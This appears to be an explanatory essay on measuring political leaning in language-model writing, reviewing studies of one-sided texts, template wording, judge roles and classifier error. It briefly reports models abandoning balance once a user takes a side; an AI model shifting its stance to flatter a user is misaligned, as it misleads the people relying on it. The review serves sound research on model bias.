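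GPT-4o mini was most consistently neutral on issues that tend to be politically contested, such as the ethics of abortion and genetic engineering. It was consistently negative about domestic violence and the Holocaust. One would hope for this selective balance, but the model also wrote almost entirely favourable texts about gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, issues that divide Americans too.

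Wording may explain part of this pattern. Four of the five most neutral issues had names that began with "the ethics of" or referred to an "impact", wording that invites discussion, while "helping the homeless" names an aim that few people would argue against. But the models leaned clearly against the death penalty when the request named "the ethics of the death penalty". Röttger and colleagues subtracted the share of texts against it from the share in favour and got about −0.5 for the largest model in each of the four families, compared with −0.04 for Democratic voters on an opinion website.

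A score of −0.5 could mean that half the texts opposed the death penalty and half were neutral, or that three-quarters opposed it and a quarter supported it. Opposition is more common than support in both cases, but users would get texts supporting the death penalty only in the second.

### The same issue in 77 writing tasks

A team led from Chalmers University of Technology applied the same approach to newer models before Sweden's 2026 election. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, from policy briefs to Instagram captions, with each request in neutral, positive and negative versions. Six models produced about 148,000 texts in Swedish. The table shows the number of proposals for which at least half of a model's answers to the neutral requests received the same grade.

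| Model | Neutral | Only in favour | Mostly in favour | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 0 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 0 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 0 | 37 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 0 | 54 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 0 | 48 |

The OpenAI model was usually balanced, while Grok and DeepSeek more often wrote texts with no opposing argument. No model was mostly against any proposal, even though the list included both lowering and raising taxes, which is hard to explain as political opinion. A neutral request inserted the whole proposal into the task, and the paper's English example is an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". A model that does what such a request implies will write in favour.

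Compliance can't fully explain the answers, because Grok's texts took the conservative position in these two cases even though this meant rejecting one proposal and accepting the other. They leaned against introducing a third legal gender and strongly favoured repealing the Gender Recognition Act.

Each model answered each request once, at temperature 0, so all the measured spread comes from differences between tasks. On the third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 25 neutral and 37 against, and refused three requests. The entropy over the three stances in those 74 texts is 1.45 bits, out of a possible 1.58. Someone who repeated a single request 20 times might have measured an entropy near zero and missed that Grok could take the other side in a different kind of text.

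The study also averaged the grades for each proposal on a scale from 2 (only for) to −2 (only against). Grok's texts on the third legal gender received every grade on the scale, so their average of −0.46 does not mean that Grok was consistently mildly opposed.

The same problem affects the comparison with political parties. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents the models as close to the centre of Swedish politics. But the party positions were coded as 2, 1, −1 or −2, never 0, so a model that wrote only neutral texts would be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever that party's politics. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but no difference between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

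### Requests that lean before the model answers

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) tested how much of a measured political leaning comes from the template. It compared templated requests with requests that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from real examples, on six topics including climate change, immigration and the war in Ukraine. Human judges rated the model-written requests about as likely as real ones to have come from a person, and the templated ones less likely.

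GPT 5.4 mini's answers were closer to neutral on average with model-written requests than with templates. On a scale from −2 to 2, its answers to supposedly neutral requests averaged 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 points with model-written requests. For requests for information about climate change, the averages were 1.63 points towards urgent action with templates and 0.39 points with model-written requests.

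Chalkidis traces the gap mainly to the phrases inserted into the templates. "The climate change and the appropriate policy response" presupposes that a response is needed, and "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" suggests that Russia is in the wrong. Climate change and Ukraine accounted for 85% of the gap, so templates don't distort every topic equally. This is a reason to discount some of the one-sidedness in *IssueBench* and the Swedish study, but we can't tell how much, because those studies used different phrases.

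Model-written requests have their own weakness, since they carry one model's idea of how people write.

The language of the request also affects the answers. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) used 36,000 test prompts on 60 political issues in English and Chinese. Language had a larger effect than the country where a model was developed on issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights. The country of development better predicted differences on US governance and foreign policy.

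### Balanced writers, decisive judges

A model that writes balanced texts may still treat the two positions unequally in other tasks. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* tested five models in different roles on questions without consensus. As answerers, the models could say yes, no or debatable. As judges, they read two short responses, one arguing for each side, and either compared them or scored each separately from 0 to 10. In debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked the winner or declared a tie.

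The table shows how often each model was neutral on 100 questions from the debate website ProCon. For a judge, "neutral" means a tie or equal scores.

| Model | Answering | Comparing two responses | Scoring separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0.3% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0.3% | 26% | 64% |
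| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 30% | 38% |

The paper suggests that training for balanced answers may create only "a facade of neutrality". The contrast between the roles is large, but they involve different tasks. The judges were instructed to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, so a judge could prefer the essay for abolition because it was better written. When GPT-4o compared the words "yes" and "no" instead of full responses, it declared a tie on 98% of the ProCon questions. Those ties don't rule out a preferred side, because GPT-4o rated both answers as poor for being so short.

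A better test would have the models judge many pairs of equally good essays on one question, by different writers. If a model nearly always chose the essay for abolition, it would probably favour that side. If its choice changed with the writer, its verdicts would reflect the quality of the essays.

Some of the answering models' neutrality also came from the prompt. Without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o's rate of neutral answers fell from 94% to 78% on the ProCon questions, and from 85% to 31% on a set of questions with conflicting evidence online. If a model gives a balanced answer only when the prompt suggests one, many ordinary users would get a one-sided answer.

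*Whose Side Are You On?* compared models' answers to direct questions with what they wrote in a more natural setting. Models were given posts by politicians in 23 countries and, for each post, chose a stance towards it from a list, wrote a reply, and wrote a comment to accompany a quotation of it. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the study kept 1,460 cases in which at least four of five multiple-choice prompts gave the same stance. The reply matched that stance in 59.8% of these cases and the comment in 55.4%, while all three methods agreed in only 48.9%.

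Few neutral stances held across all three methods, so a neutral answer to a direct question is weak evidence that a model will stay neutral when it replies to a politician.

### How coding errors enter the spread

As with shorter answers, a model that labels free text can add entropy by mislabeling it. In *IssueBench*, two people who graded 500 texts disagreed on only 14, so the scale was clear to human readers. The best automatic classifier had a macro F1 of 0.77 out of 1 against their labels. Macro F1 accounts for both missed and false labels and gives each category equal weight.

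In most of its errors, the classifier confused "only" with "mostly", and it almost never mistook a supportive text for an opposing one. Merging "only" and "mostly" raised the score to 0.88. Entropy over five grades is therefore more vulnerable to classification errors than entropy over three stances.

For example, suppose that every text a model writes is mostly for keeping the death penalty. If the classifier grades 80% of them correctly, 15% as "only for" and 5% as neutral, the measured entropy is 0.88 bits, although the true entropy is zero. Merging the two favourable grades reduces the measured entropy to 0.29 bits. But merging removes the distinction between a text that mentions the opposing case and one that doesn't, so a researcher should use all five grades to measure balance and three stances to measure spread.

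If researchers know the error rate, they can correct the shares. With two stances and the same error rate e in both directions, a measured share q implies a true share p of:

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

With a 10% error rate, if the measured share of texts against the death penalty is 30%, the implied true share is 25%. The implied true share falls to zero when the measured share is 10%, because errors alone would produce that result.

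This correction assumes that the error rate is the same for all texts, which is doubtful. In Chalkidis's study, the three models that graded the answers agreed less on the more hedged responses to model-written requests (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on responses to templated requests (0.91). They agreed least on the war in Ukraine, where the Chinese model DeepSeek differed most from the American and European ones. A classifier's leaning can therefore shift the results in one direction.

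Classifier errors don't always raise the entropy. If 20 nearly identical texts contain the same awkward sentence, a classifier may misread all of them the same way. The entropy will then be zero, as it should be, but the reported stance will be wrong.

Weakly expressed stances cause a different problem, because the result depends on how strong a leaning must be to count. Suppose ten texts lean gently towards keeping the death penalty and ten towards abolishing it. A classifier that counts gentle leanings as neutral would report 20 neutral texts and zero entropy, while one that counts every leaning would report an even split and 1 bit, though both applied their own rules correctly. Chalkidis lowered the threshold for "mostly" from 90% of a text supporting one position to 75%, so the same text could count as neutral in *IssueBench* and as partisan in the later study.

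Weak stances may matter more in practice than wrong labels, since they were far more common among the responses that annotators rechecked for *Whose Side Are You On?*. In a separate check, the study's classifier correctly labeled 31 of 35 replies but only 28 of 35 comments. With so few cases, its accuracy on comments could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 90%.

The classifier in the Swedish study was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the developer of one of the six tested models. The team had prepared 540 texts for human coding but had not finished that check when it published the results. Coding error alone is unlikely to explain large differences, such as 77 neutral majorities for the OpenAI model and 9 for Grok, but it might explain small ones.

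### Whether uniform balance reflects disagreement

If a model gives the same balanced answer 20 times, it may have learned that people disagree about the question, or it may have learned to sound neutral about politics. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, post-training raised the share of neutral answers to multiple-choice questions from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen.

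But a model trained to give balanced answers may still understand a dispute well, just as a civil servant trained to be impartial may. We should judge its balance by whether it gives both sides when informed people disagree and not when they agree.

In *IssueBench*, GPT-4o mini is neutral on some issues but not others, which is some evidence that it is sensitive to disagreement. A model with only a general habit of sounding neutral would also have presented two sides on the Holocaust. However, training could produce the same pattern by teaching the model to be careful with a list of familiar topics such as abortion. That explanation fits the model's favourable texts on other contested issues better than a general sensitivity to disagreement does.

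Writing a one-sided text on request doesn't show that a model's balance is false. The OpenAI model in the Swedish study was neutral on most proposals, but its texts took the requested side 83% of the time when the request was positive and 98% when it was negative. Writing for either side requires knowing its arguments, so the result is compatible with the model understanding the dispute well.

Balance is more suspicious when the prompt asks for only one side. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to write positively about an issue, at least half its texts were "mostly for" on 77 of the 212 issues, which means they mentioned the other side although the prompt hadn't asked for it. The corresponding figure for negative requests was 86. If these additions appeared as often on settled issues as on contested ones, they would look like a habit rather than a response to ambiguity.

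Balanced answers are also poor evidence that a model gives weight to both positions if the balance disappears when the user takes a side. In the five-turn conversations that Nogueira and colleagues ran, each of the nine large models stayed balanced with all three kinds of user on at most about 5% of topics.

Unfamiliar disputes would provide a stronger test. A researcher could invent a town where residents disagree about reopening a quarry and describe the jobs, noise and effects on a river. The model couldn't have learned that this topic is sensitive. The researcher would then write two versions that differ only in whether informed residents are divided or agree, and collect 20 free-text answers to each. The same comparison should include familiar questions, such as whether to execute murderers and whether to execute shoplifters.

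A model that has learned a list of sensitive topics would be balanced about executing murderers but might take a side in both versions of the quarry question. A model that is neutral by default would be balanced on every question, including whether to execute shoplifters. A model that responds to disagreement would be more balanced about the quarry when residents are divided.

The model could still produce the last result by copying the word "divided" from the prompt. To check this, the researcher could leave out any statement about how opinion divides and give only the residents' reasons. Some versions would give strong reasons on both sides, and others would give strong reasons on one side and mistaken ones on the other. The model would then have to work out from the reasons whether the question has more than one defensible answer.
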